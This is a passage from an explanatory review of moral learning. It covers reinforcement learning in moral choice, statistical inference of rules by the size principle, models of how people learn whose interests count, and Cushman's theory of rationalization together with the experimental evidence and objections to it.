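People can also learn which of their actions benefit others, and this ability seems to be partly separate from the willingness to help. In *Anterior cingulate cortex*, Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020) discuss an experiment by Basile and colleagues on monkeys whose anterior cingulate cortex had been removed. The monkeys could no longer learn which actions helped another monkey, but they still performed the helpful actions they had already learned.

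*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025) provides related evidence from patients. It compares 28 people with damage to this region, low in the front of the brain, with 21 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people. Everyone did a task in which they learned to win points for another person, for themselves, or for nobody. Compared with both other groups, the patients with ventromedial damage did worse when playing for another person than when playing for nobody, so their difficulty was not just with learning in general. Westhoff, Blankenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, also found that young people who were better at understanding others' feelings learned better on others' behalf.

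If people rely more on model-free control whenever others are affected, they should do so for rewards as well as shocks. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, Huang, Du and Zhen (2026) tested 92 adults with a different version of the two-step task. On each turn, players chose between the spaceships in one of two pairs. Each ship always flew to the same one of two planets, and the number of points available on each planet changed gradually. A player who remembered where each ship went could apply what she had just learned with one pair to the other, so planning earned more points.

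People won an average of 662 points for themselves and 624 for an anonymous future participant. Planning influenced their choices less when they played for the other person (0.24) than when they played for themselves (0.37). The influence of cached values was about the same, but people updated those values more slowly when playing for the other person. People who generally cared more about others' payoffs showed a smaller drop in planning, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

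In the shock experiment, people planned about as much for a stranger as for themselves and became more model-free, while in the spaceship experiment they planned less for a stranger and did not rely more on cached values. The simplest explanation is that people didn't want to work as hard to win points for someone they would never meet. Hurting a stranger is wrong, but few people feel obliged to try their hardest at a video game for one. The two tasks also differed in whether planning improved the outcome, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast is due to harm. Huang and colleagues mention another study, by Navidi and colleagues, in which people planned equally for themselves and for someone else who was in the room judging their performance. These experiments don't support a general rule that people become more model-free whenever their choices affect another person.

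### Learning which strategy to rely on

In all of these games, people learned what followed from choosing a picture. They may also learn something more general. Suppose a manager tells her team a comforting lie about the company's finances, and they stop trusting her when they find out. She might learn only to avoid lying about finances. Or she might learn that breaking moral rules for the sake of a good result tends to backfire, and become less willing to break a promise the following week.

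Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, call the second kind of learning metacognitive, because it changes how much a person relies on a way of making decisions. They gave people 13 different dilemmas based on historical events, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In each, one option followed a moral rule and the other looked better on a simple count of costs and benefits. After each choice, participants read what happened. For one group, choices that followed the costs and benefits always turned out well and choices that followed the rule always turned out badly. For the other group, it was the reverse. The rule sometimes favoured acting and sometimes doing nothing, so participants couldn't succeed just by learning to say yes.

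In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last when such choices turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% when they turned out badly. The same kind of learning appeared in all four experiments, which had 2,328 participants in total.

The effects also extended to charitable donations. In the second experiment, people divided £200 between a charity promoting trials that deliberately infect volunteers to speed up vaccine development and a charity supporting conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost–benefit choices succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from those who had seen them fail. In the fourth experiment, participants donated about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers, so they were probably not just trying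 to please the experimenters.

The evidence about donations is weaker than it first appears. The third experiment, with 834 people, found no clear effect on donations across all participants, but did find one among those whose choices suggested metacognitive learning. The fourth experiment tested for an effect only in such people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups, but they couldn't randomly assign who would be a metacognitive learner. Someone who already favoured weighing costs and benefits might more easily look like a metacognitive learner in the group where that strategy worked, which could exaggerate the difference in donations.

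This experiment was not designed to distinguish well between model-based and model-free learning about strategies. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) therefore put a moral dilemma into a two-step task. Participants imagined directing a runaway wagon full of pathogens. If they sent it left, it might contaminate a reservoir and infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of its victims. If they sent it right, it might kill a colleague working on a closed track. Going left followed the rules against killing and against using closed tracks, but it put more lives at risk.

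In 30% of rounds, a computer error sent the wagon the wrong way. Either track could then turn out safe or harmful, with chances that drifted over the 125 rounds. The researchers modelled the planned value of each strategy like this:

value of weighing costs and benefits = 0.7 × value of closed track + 0.3 × value of reservoir track

value of following the rules = 0.3 × value of closed track + 0.7 × value of reservoir track

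Suppose a woman follows the rules, but an error sends the wagon down the closed track, where her colleague escapes. All values start at 0, a good outcome is worth 1, and her learning rate is 0.5. If she is a model-free learner, she credits the strategy she used, so the value of following the rules rises to 0.5. If she is a model-based learner, she raises the value of the closed track to 0.5, which makes following the rules worth 0.15 and weighing costs and benefits worth 0.35. She is then more likely to send the wagon right next time.

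The 130 participants in the analysis usually repeated their previous choice. When the computer had carried out that choice, they did so 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had made an error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. Tahmasebi and colleagues take this to show both kinds of learning, which have opposite effects on the next choice after an error and here roughly cancel out. In their model, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%.

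But participants might also have ignored the rounds with errors, reasoning that they could learn nothing about their own decision from a computer's mistake, and that would produce the same flat result. And because everyone faced the same dilemma 125 times, the experiment could not distinguish someone who learned to trust the rules from someone who learned to send the wagon left. The researchers acknowledge this second problem and plan to vary the dilemmas.

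### Did people's sense of right and wrong change?

Ayars objected that Cushman's evidence did not show that a person's history of reward and punishment affects her moral judgments. The experiments by Maier and colleagues come closest to answering this objection, because the researchers controlled what participants experienced, and the participants' choices changed as a result. Their moral judgments changed less. Participants rated how morally right the proposed action was before each choice. These ratings shifted significantly in only one of the two groups in the first experiment and in neither group in the second, though an analysis across the experiments found an overall effect.

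A person can make different choices without changing her moral views. She may think lying is as bad as ever, but now doubt that a lie will help. Such changes in expectations probably aren't the whole explanation, because people who had seen cost–benefit choices succeed also agreed more with general statements in favour of harming some people to help a larger number. In one of these statements, the harm is necessary for helping the others, so doubts about whether it would work should not matter.

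Even so, the results give little support to the mechanism that Ayars was criticizing. In the second experiment, Maier and colleagues asked people to imagine harmless versions of violent acts, such as firing a prop gun, and found that the training had no detectable effect on how averse they felt. The training did change people's predictions about which choices would turn out well. This suggests that they had learned what to expect from each strategy, not a new aversion, although people who had come to dislike an option might also have predicted that it would turn out badly to justify the dislike. The experiment was also a weak test of cached values, because thirteen stories about different acts were unlikely to undo an aversion to shooting people that had built up since childhood.

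People can learn to make life-and-death choices by a rule that has no moral content. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as small figures inside the spots of a die, and in the first experiment both groups had the same number of people. The computer marked one choice as "correct", which was always the die with more spots for some participants and the die with fewer for others. Participants learned the rule within 30 rounds and kept following it after the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, participants abandoned the rule when following it would have meant saving fewer people. They had probably learned to break ties the way the experimenters wanted, without coming to believe that the number of spots mattered morally.

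Outside the laboratory, people often find out late, or never, what their choices did to others, and they may overlook some of the effects. UCI School of Social Sciences' *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Lieder, describes work on this problem. According to the announcement, people who attend to how their past actions affected distant strangers learn to give strangers more consideration, while people who attend mainly to their own group become more tribal. If that holds up, two people could learn opposite lessons from the same consequences.

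Learning to rely on rules also seems to be harder than learning to rely on costs and benefits. In Maier and colleagues' second experiment, metacognitive learning best explained the choices of 89% of people in the group where cost–benefit choices succeeded, but only 28% in the group where following rules did. The researchers suggest this is because there are many moral rules but only one cost–benefit strategy. Someone who finds that telling the truth worked out well has learned little about whether to break a promise. Participants knew these rules before the experiment, so it could change how much they relied on them but couldn't show how they had acquired them.

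## Can moral rules be inferred statistically from a few examples?

Children usually hear about moral rules from adults, and the philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks they learn most of them this way. According to May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023), Nichols doubts that anyone learns "Respect your elders" the way a rat learns to avoid an electrified corner of its cage. He says a parent would be sadistic to rely on reward and punishment when she could just state the rule.

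Parents rarely state a rule in full. A father who says "Don't!" when his daughter tips sand onto the kitchen floor doesn't say whether she would also break the rule by leaving her brother's sand there. Mikhail thought that children draw such distinctions with the help of an innate moral grammar. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued that children could infer these distinctions statistically. Such learning might also explain where people get the rule against intentional harm in the hybrid theory suggested by Ayars, one of Nichols's co-authors.

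### The size principle

May explains the main idea with dice. A friend has several dice with six to ten sides each. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times out of sight, and reports a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a ten-sided die rolls below 6 only half the time, while a six-sided die does so five-sixths of the time. Twelve such rolls in a row are therefore about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

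This is the size principle. When several hypotheses fit the evidence and one is nested inside another, the smaller one gains more support. For a rule, the calculation is:

probability of the examples, given the rule = (1 / number of cases the rule forbids)^(number of examples)

Suppose the narrow rule "don't put sand on the floor" covers 4 kinds of case, such as tipping it from a bucket or shaking it out of a shoe. The wide rule "don't put sand on the floor or let it get there" covers 12, those 4 and 8 more, such as holding the door open for a sandy dog. The girl hears her father object three times, always to someone putting sand on the floor. If he draws his examples at random from what the rule forbids, each had a 1 in 4 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 12 chance under the wide one. Each example therefore favours the narrow rule by 3 to 1, and all three together favour it by 3 ×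 3 × 3 = 27 to 1.

She also has to account for what she expected beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, does this by multiplying the prior odds by the support from the evidence. If she first thought the wide rule was ten times as likely, the odds end at 27 to 10 in favour of the narrow rule. After two examples, the wide rule would still have been slightly more likely. If her father had objected even once to sand that she merely let in, she could have ruled out the narrow rule.

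Nichols applies the same reasoning to intention. May gives the example of one child who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion and another who sets off the fire alarm knowing that a classmate will cry. The harms people cause on purpose are a subset of the harms they foresee, so if adults object only to harms caused on purpose, a child should infer the narrower rule. This gives a third explanation of why harm as a means seems worse than harm as a side effect, alongside Cushman's learned action values and Crockett's pruning. But May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays. The theory also has to explain how people learn these wider rules, presumably from hearing complaints about such wrongs.

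### Learning made-up rules

Nichols and colleagues tested the idea by teaching people unfamiliar rules. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, describes how participants saw examples of somebody breaking a rule by doing something that caused an outcome. They then applied the rule to other acts, but not to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome, unless the examples had included such failures.

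*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough to produce this pattern. The size principle gives only modest support after one example (3 to 1 in the sand case), so participants probably already expected rules to be about acts. A nativist could say this expectation is innate.

Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people form an "overhypothesis", a general expectation about what rules are like, based on the rules they already know. Someone who has opened three bags of marbles, each all one colour, needs to see only one blue marble from a fourth bag to guess that the rest are blue. Similarly, someone who has mostly met rules about acts will expect the next rule to be about acts. In their experiments, people who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were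 more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome.

So a few new rules can shift the expectation, as Ayars and Nichols predicted. But this doesn't show that people learned the expectation in the first place, because evidence could also shift an innate bias.

Learners also have to decide about acts that nobody has mentioned. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus contrast the assumption that whatever nobody has forbidden is permitted with the assumption that whatever nobody has permitted is forbidden. Mikhail treats the first assumption as part of an innate grammar, while Nichols argues that people could learn it from the way others teach. If a host tells a guest, "Don't go into the study," she will assume that she can enter the other rooms, because if most were off limits, it would have been easier to list the few that weren't. If he says, "You can use the kitchen and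 the bathroom," she will hesitate before opening any other door.

### Ribbons on an island

The experiments on acts and omissions have a simpler explanation. People may just extend a rule to whatever resembles the examples, and one act resembles another more than it resembles doing nothing. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) held resemblance constant in *Rational learners and parochial norms*.

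The 480 adult participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants belonged to two cartoon groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

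The researchers varied how much of the population belonged to the group with the violations. If the rule covers everyone, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all four examples to come from that group when it is a fifth of the island, but much less surprising when it is four fifths. The table compares the adults' answers with those of a simulated learner that uses the size principle and starts with no preference between the two rules.

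| Share of the island in the group with the violations | Simulated learner applies the rule to the other group | Adults apply the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults responded to group size in the direction that the size principle predicts, which resemblance can't explain. This result also counts against the theory that people automatically treat a group's rules as applying only to that group, since such a bias should have the same effect at any group size.

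However, the adults were far more willing than the simulated learner to apply the rule to everyone. Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior expectation that rules apply widely, but no single prior fits these averages. The formula gives the adults' answers only if the prior odds in favour of the wider rule are about 240 to 1 in the first row, 10 to 1 in the second and 2 to 1 in the third. Participants may have started with different expectations, and some may have guessed, so individuals could still have been reasoning statistically. As a group, though, they responded to the numbers much less than they should have under the formula.

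The researchers also tested 120 children with the 20% and 80% versions. Seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the group with the violations in 33% of scored trials when that group was small, and in 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody and showed no sensitivity to group size (8% and 15%), although the rules they stated in their own words did show some. This fits poorly with a theory of how young children acquire rules, especially since Partington and colleagues cite evidence that children have a subtle understanding of rules by age three. Young children can probably do the statistics, since three- and four-year-olds in an earlier study by Kushnir and others used similar evidence to work out which toys someone preferred.

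The rules were also about ribbons and hats, and breaking them hurt nobody. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different expectations about moral rules.

### Inferring whose interests count

People also have to learn how much weight to give to different people's interests, for example when a brother and a stranger both need help. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a model of how a child could infer this from what adults do. It assumes that people give some weight to each of six things: themselves, their kin, their own group, all people, those they have a reciprocal relationship with, and members of a wider cooperative community. The value that one person places on another is then:

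value placed on a person = personal attachment + sum of the weights of all the relationships that apply

Suppose a mother gives kin a weight of 0.5, her own group 0.2 and all people 0.1. Leaving personal attachments aside, these add up to 0.8 for her sister, 0.3 for a neighbour from her group and 0.1 for a foreigner. Her son doesn't know these weights, but he sees her spend a weekend helping her sister move and only an hour helping the neighbour. From enough choices like these, he can infer her weights and predict how she would treat a cousin he has never met. The model also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so he can also learn something about her friends by watching her.

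Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner mostly observed its own kin and group. It soon inferred their weights fairly accurately but remained very uncertain about the other group. The simulations gave the learner plenty of evidence, between 500 and 2,000 observed decisions, though no two were the same.

The son might know exactly what his mother values and still not share her values. The model therefore adds two ways for learners to change their own weights. They can move their weights towards those of people they care about, beginning with a caregiver, or adjust them to fit their attachments. As an example of the second, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a homophobic father who discovers that his child is gay. His weights imply that he should care less about the child than he does, and he can remove the conflict by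 giving more weight to all people. Conversely, in the simulations, a learner who came to hate one person gave less weight to the wider categories that included that person.

Feelings still matter in this theory because attachments help determine which values a learner adopts. The simulations show that a learner of this kind could acquire moral values from other people's behaviour, but they don't show that children learn this way. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) later applied a related model to human moral judgments, aiming to build self-driving cars that could learn from those judgments.

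### Where do the examples and the candidate rules come from?

The 27 to 1 ratio in favour of the narrow sand rule depends on the father choosing his examples at random from everything the rule forbids. Suppose instead that he just reacts to what he notices, and he notices a girl tipping out a bucket but not a girl walking past some sand. He would then give the same three examples whichever rule he had in mind, so they would favour neither rule, and the odds would stay at 10 to 1 for the wide one. If the girl assumed that his examples were random, she would treat them as evidence for the narrow rule when they only reflected what he tends to notice.

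Deliberate teaching would make her inference safer. A father who wanted her to learn the wide rule would mention a case of letting sand in, so if he never does, he probably doesn't mean the wide rule. May reports that in a collection of recorded conversations, adults often told children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. This supports Nichols's claim about what children hear, but it doesn't show whether the adults were trying to teach the limits of a rule or just to stop whatever was happening.

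The calculation also considered only two rules. "Don't put sand on the floor while Dad is watching" fits the examples too, and it covers fewer cases than either of them, so the size principle favours it even more. Partington and colleagues note that a learner who gave every logically possible rule the same prior probability would favour a rule that covered only the examples she had already seen, and would never generalize. To generalize, she needs some prior sense of which rules are plausible.

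Overhypotheses can provide part of this, but the girl can't learn to expect rules about acts unless she can already distinguish doing something from letting it happen. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues likewise give their learner the six categories from the start, and leave open whether people are born sensitive to them. They compare their approach to Chomskyan theories in which children adjust the settings of innate principles. A nativist could therefore accept the size principle and argue that the distinctions it uses are innate. The experiments are better evidence against innate rules with a fixed scope than against innate concepts.

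The theory still leaves a role for reinforcement learning. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom list the exceptions. May suggests that children learn some of these by finding that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one hardly hurts. Nichols claims only that reinforcement learning can't explain moral judgment unless people also represent rules. Participants in his experiments presumably felt no outrage when a Glerk wore a ribbon, which illustrates why he also accepts that normal moral judgment requires emotion.

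### The rule here and the right rule

Partington and colleagues mention the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A Mbuti child who heard complaints only about thefts from other Mbuti would be reasoning well if she concluded that the rule didn't protect villagers. She would be right about her community's rule, but that wouldn't make robbing a villager acceptable. Partington and colleagues call this problem "garbage in, garbage out" and suggest giving learners evidence of more inclusive rules.

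*Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule is different from understanding it. Someone who understands a rule can ask what it is for and whether another rule would serve that purpose better. If only men may vote, a learner can infer this from examples, but she will struggle to find a purpose for voting rights that applies to men and not to women. The post also raises the question of whether most deontological rules could survive this kind of scrutiny.

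Nichols has a partial answer, because he doesn't rely only on the quality of the inference. In his 2021 book *Rational rules*, he also argues that at least some central parts of our moral systems are good at helping people achieve common goals. According to May, one reason is that rules about acts are easy to follow and enforce. Helping people achieve common goals is a reason to keep a rule, but this has to be shown for each rule, and a rule that lets a community rob its neighbours might serve the community's goals very well.

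People may also draw inferences from how widely others agree. *Rational learners and metaethics*, by Ayars and Nichols, reports experiments in which people used consensus as evidence that a moral claim is true universally and not just relative to some group. This is often sensible. Nichols compares it to an Australian child who assumes July is a winter month everywhere until she hears people in films call it summer. But agreement is stronger evidence when people reach their views independently. A thousand people who learned a rule from the same few elders provide little more evidence than the elders do.

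Some moral change doesn't look like inference from examples of violations. May notes that American attitudes towards gay people improved across many age groups and religious denominations within a few decades. He doubts that this happened because an authority told everyone to apply "Love thy neighbor" more widely. He thinks a larger factor was that people already loved children, friends and co-workers who then came out, and found that they couldn't respect those relationships while condemning other people just like their loved ones.

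## How do implicitly learned values become stated moral beliefs?

The people in Nichols's experiments worked out rules from other people's behaviour, but people can also draw conclusions from their own. A woman who notices that she keeps avoiding a new colleague may decide that he is untrustworthy, although she had never thought so before. Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people can turn habits, instincts and social norms into beliefs in much the same way.

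A person acting rationally works out what to do from her beliefs and desires. When she rationalizes, she acts first, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and often adopts them. This looks like a mistake, because someone who wants a cookie, knows that the cookies are in the kitchen and wanders into the living room gains nothing by deciding that she never wanted one.

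Cushman argues that rationalization can be useful because many acts come from processes that don't involve reasoning but still tend to get things right. He agrees that it would be useless if every act came from either good reasoning or error, but natural selection has shaped people's instincts, reward and punishment their habits, and cultural evolution their norms. Suppose a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous. If she explains her reaction by deciding that snakes are dangerous, she is wrong about why she recoiled, but she gains a true belief that she can use elsewhere. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

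### From a reluctance to a principle

Suppose that Tom, as a boy, repeated friends' secrets several times. Each time, the friend found out and got upset, and the value Tom attached to repeating secrets dropped. He has forgotten these episodes but is still reluctant to repeat secrets. A neighbour asks him why his friend Anna is getting divorced. Anna has told him why, but he feels uneasy and changes the subject.

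On the way home, Tom wonders why he did that. In Cushman's theory, his answer should roughly follow Bayes' rule. Suppose he considers three explanations, and multiplies the prior probability of each by the chance that he would have changed the subject if it were true:

| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance he would change the subject | Product | Probability after the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
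| He thinks repeating secrets hurts people, and he doesn't want to hurt them | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 63% |
| He dislikes talking about divorce | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 21% |
| He doesn't mind gossip and was just tired | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 16% |

The first explanation was half as likely as the third before the conversation, but it is now four times as likely. Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning when a program infers someone's goals from her actions. Cushman claims only that simpler mental processes may approximate the calculation, not that people carry it out.

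Tom now adopts the principle that it is wrong to repeat what people say in confidence. A week later, his manager asks him for the names behind an anonymous staff survey. Tom has never done anything like this, and the request doesn't make him uneasy, but he refuses because the principle covers it. He can also explain the principle to his daughter, so she can learn it without upsetting her own friends.

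### When the principle goes too far

Tom could have stated his principle narrowly, as "it is wrong to repeat a secret when this would only hurt the person who confided it", or more widely, as "it is wrong to repeat a secret for any reason". He would have been equally likely to change the subject under either principle, so his behaviour gives him no reason to prefer one over the other. If he starts out thinking the wider principle is twice as likely, perhaps because it is simpler, he will still think so after taking his behaviour into account.

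Then Anna tells him that she has been having blackouts and still drives a school bus. The wider principle requires Tom to keep quiet. But he never learned as a child to keep a secret like this one, because none of the secrets he repeated then was dangerous to keep.

Tom could also be wrong about why secrets matter, because his cached value doesn't include the reason and he has to supply one from his other beliefs. A boy whose parents punished him for telling a teacher about his father's drinking might grow up with the same reluctance and adopt the same principle, even though telling the teacher was a good idea.

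One of Cushman's examples has a similar problem. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of these are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but the taboo extends to some harmless relatives. Cushman suggests that a mother who avoids the seafood only because others do might conclude that it is dangerous, and so keep it away from her baby and from sick people too. In a commentary published with the article, the psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that most of the mothers interviewed in the original study already believed that the foods were risky. So the example shows how people could form a belief by following a norm, but it doesn't show that these mothers formed theirs that way.

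### Why store the same lesson twice?

Tom already avoided repeating secrets, but he could still gain from believing that he should. Cushman argues that it is useful to have the same information in more than one form. Most people know immediately that 25 + 25 is 50, but have to work out 26 + 52. A cached value is like the memorized sum, which is quick to recall, and a principle is like the rules of addition, which take effort but work for any numbers.

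Cushman calls the transfer of information between such forms representational exchange. Rationalization is one example. Information can also move from planning to habit, as when a skier repeatedly imagines a course so that she won't have to think about it during the race. The exchange can happen between people too. A child who watches her mother open a jar might copy the movements, or she might work out what her mother wants and find her own way to get it.

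On Cushman's account, a man who keeps his promises out of habit could notice that he always keeps them, infer that doing so is valuable, and come to value it. This could explain how a habit that stores no value, like those in Collins's theory, might still lead to a moral belief.

The philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach doubt that people rationalize their habits at all. A man who switches on the light in a dark room already wants to see and believes that the switch works. If he does it where a baby is sleeping, he says he forgot instead of inventing a reason for waking the baby. This objection is good when the purpose of a habit is obvious, but weaker for someone like Tom, who no longer remembers what made him reluctant. Cushman gives forgetting as one reason a habit may contain information that a person's beliefs lack.

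### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Cushman's theory requires that people really change their beliefs and desires to fit what they have done. Much of the evidence for such changes comes from a method the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rate all the items again. Usually, the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's rating goes down.

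Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates two posters 7 out of 10, but her ratings vary a little from day to day and average 6.5 for the first poster and 7.5 for the second. She will probably choose the second, because she already likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will probably be closer to those averages, so the chosen poster will seem to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point. In Chen and Risen's experiments, the same pattern appeared between two rankings that people completed before they made any choice.

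Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed the problem by simulating people whose true preferences never changed. The simulated ratings still moved apart, and more so after difficult choices than after easy ones. Psychologists had taken that difference as a sign of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict.

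Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later found a mistake in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof but recovered part of the result. The effect still appears in experiments that avoid the problem Chen and Risen described. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that selective publication explained it.

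Johansson and colleagues (2013) misled people about which of two faces they had picked as more attractive. People later became more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected, and rated them as more attractive. Their existing preferences can't easily explain this, since they had preferred the other face at first.

Choosing changes preferences, but often not by much. In a 2010 study that Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and people then liked that destination more. Dahl and Waltzer point out that the average increase was 0.08 points on a six-point scale. They also note that Cushman's definition of rationalization requires people to make up beliefs or desires to explain the change, which the study didn't show anyone doing.

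### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would make up reasons for moral views they hadn't expressed. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked them to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. By then, a hidden strip of paper had come off the page, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

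Participants noticed slightly under half of the reversals, even counting those they only claimed afterwards to have noticed, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters read transcripts without knowing the original answers, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued against their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given a strong rating, but they missed 31% of reversals even when they had chosen the extreme ratings of 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice reversals than others.

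Some participants may have thought they had misread the statement earlier, and then felt awkward about changing their answer. The researchers tried to prevent this by saying that they had no agenda and wouldn't judge anyone's opinions, and by asking repeatedly afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. The study shows that people can quickly find reasons for a moral position they think they hold. It doesn't show whether anyone would have kept the new view, because the researchers explained the trick straight away. In Cushman's theory, people must also adopt those reasons and use them later.

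None of these experiments tracks the same people as they learn a reluctance, form a principle from it, and apply that principle to a new case. Researchers could test this sequence by teaching people to avoid an option that hurts someone, waiting until they had forgotten the details, and then asking only half of them why they avoid it. If Cushman is right, those who were asked for a reason should handle new cases differently from the others.

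### Reasons for other people

Haidt thought people give moral reasons mainly to influence others. Cushman accepts that persuasion explains part of rationalization, and thinks his own theory explains another part. People may even convince themselves first because this makes them more convincing to others.

The cognitive scientists Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think the two theories make conflicting predictions. If people rationalize to improve their own decisions, being watched shouldn't matter much. But people rationalize less when they have acted in private. Having to give reasons also pushes people towards what their culture approves of. In a study from 2000, participants in Hong Kong chose compromise options more often when they had to justify their choices, while participants in the United States chose them less often.

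Altay and Mercier can also explain why people later act on their rationalizations. If Tom tells his neighbour that he never repeats a secret and then repeats one the following week, he will look like a hypocrite. He might therefore stick to his principle to protect his reputation, even if he learned nothing from stating it.

Cushman cites two findings that would be hard to explain this way: choosing also changes preferences in monkeys and in people who can't remember what they chose. However, both findings come from versions of Brehm's method, so they may have the problem Chen and Risen identified. For now, the effect of an audience is good evidence that reputation matters, but it doesn't rule out that people also learn something from explaining themselves.

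### Keeping the change

The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that Cushman leaves out the most typical kind of rationalization. Suppose, for example, that a customer at a newsstand should get $1 in change, but the cashier hands her $20 by mistake. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week. She keeps the money, though she would think it plainly wrong for anyone else to do so.

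She rationalizes before she acts, and might have returned the money if she hadn't found an excuse. She makes the excuse because she wants the $19, and it doesn't draw on any hidden knowledge from instinct, habit or custom. Ellis and Schwitzgebel add that such reasoning makes honest discussion difficult. If a friend convinces her that the damp newspaper is irrelevant, she will look for another excuse, because the newspaper was never her real reason. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) argue that rationalization may also play a large part in the work of moral philosophers and psychologists, and that it typically leaves people more confident than they should be.

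Cushman acknowledges that rationalization sometimes does harm, but holds that "on average, over time, it pays". The philosopher Jason D'Cruz replies that this is an empirical claim. He distinguishes two kinds of rationalization, one that extracts information from instincts, norms and habits and one that starts from wishful thinking, and asks whether the same mental process produces both. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) also argues that Cushman goes too far in claiming that rationalization is mostly right on average, since it may work in some areas of life and fail in many important ones.

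Cushman's argument therefore supports Tom much better than the customer. But either of them may find it hard to tell which kind of case they are in, since Tom might also have changed the subject because he was afraid of Anna.

A reason can still be correct even if someone finds it only after making a judgment. The psychologist Wim De Neys describes experiments with puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? People who are good at these puzzles often give the right answer (5 cents) immediately, but struggle to justify it until they have had time to think. Arithmetic can then confirm their answer. Moral reasons are harder to check, but people can test whether the reason they give affects their judgments. In interviews by Dahl and colleagues, 81% of people said it was wrong to push one person to his death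 to save five, and nearly half of those pointed out that the person pushed had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers said that he had tried to kill the five, only 27% still thought it was wrong. So the reason people gave did affect their judgments, though it may have affected their feelings before they put it into words.

### When the feeling doesn't change

Railton observed that some acts keep feeling wrong even when there is a plausible case for them, but many of the people in the park had no such trouble with the reversed statements. Hall and colleagues see this as a problem for theories that base moral judgment on gut feelings, because the reversed statements should have felt wrong. The difference may arise because people feel much more strongly about pushing a man off a bridge than about a general statement on email surveillance.

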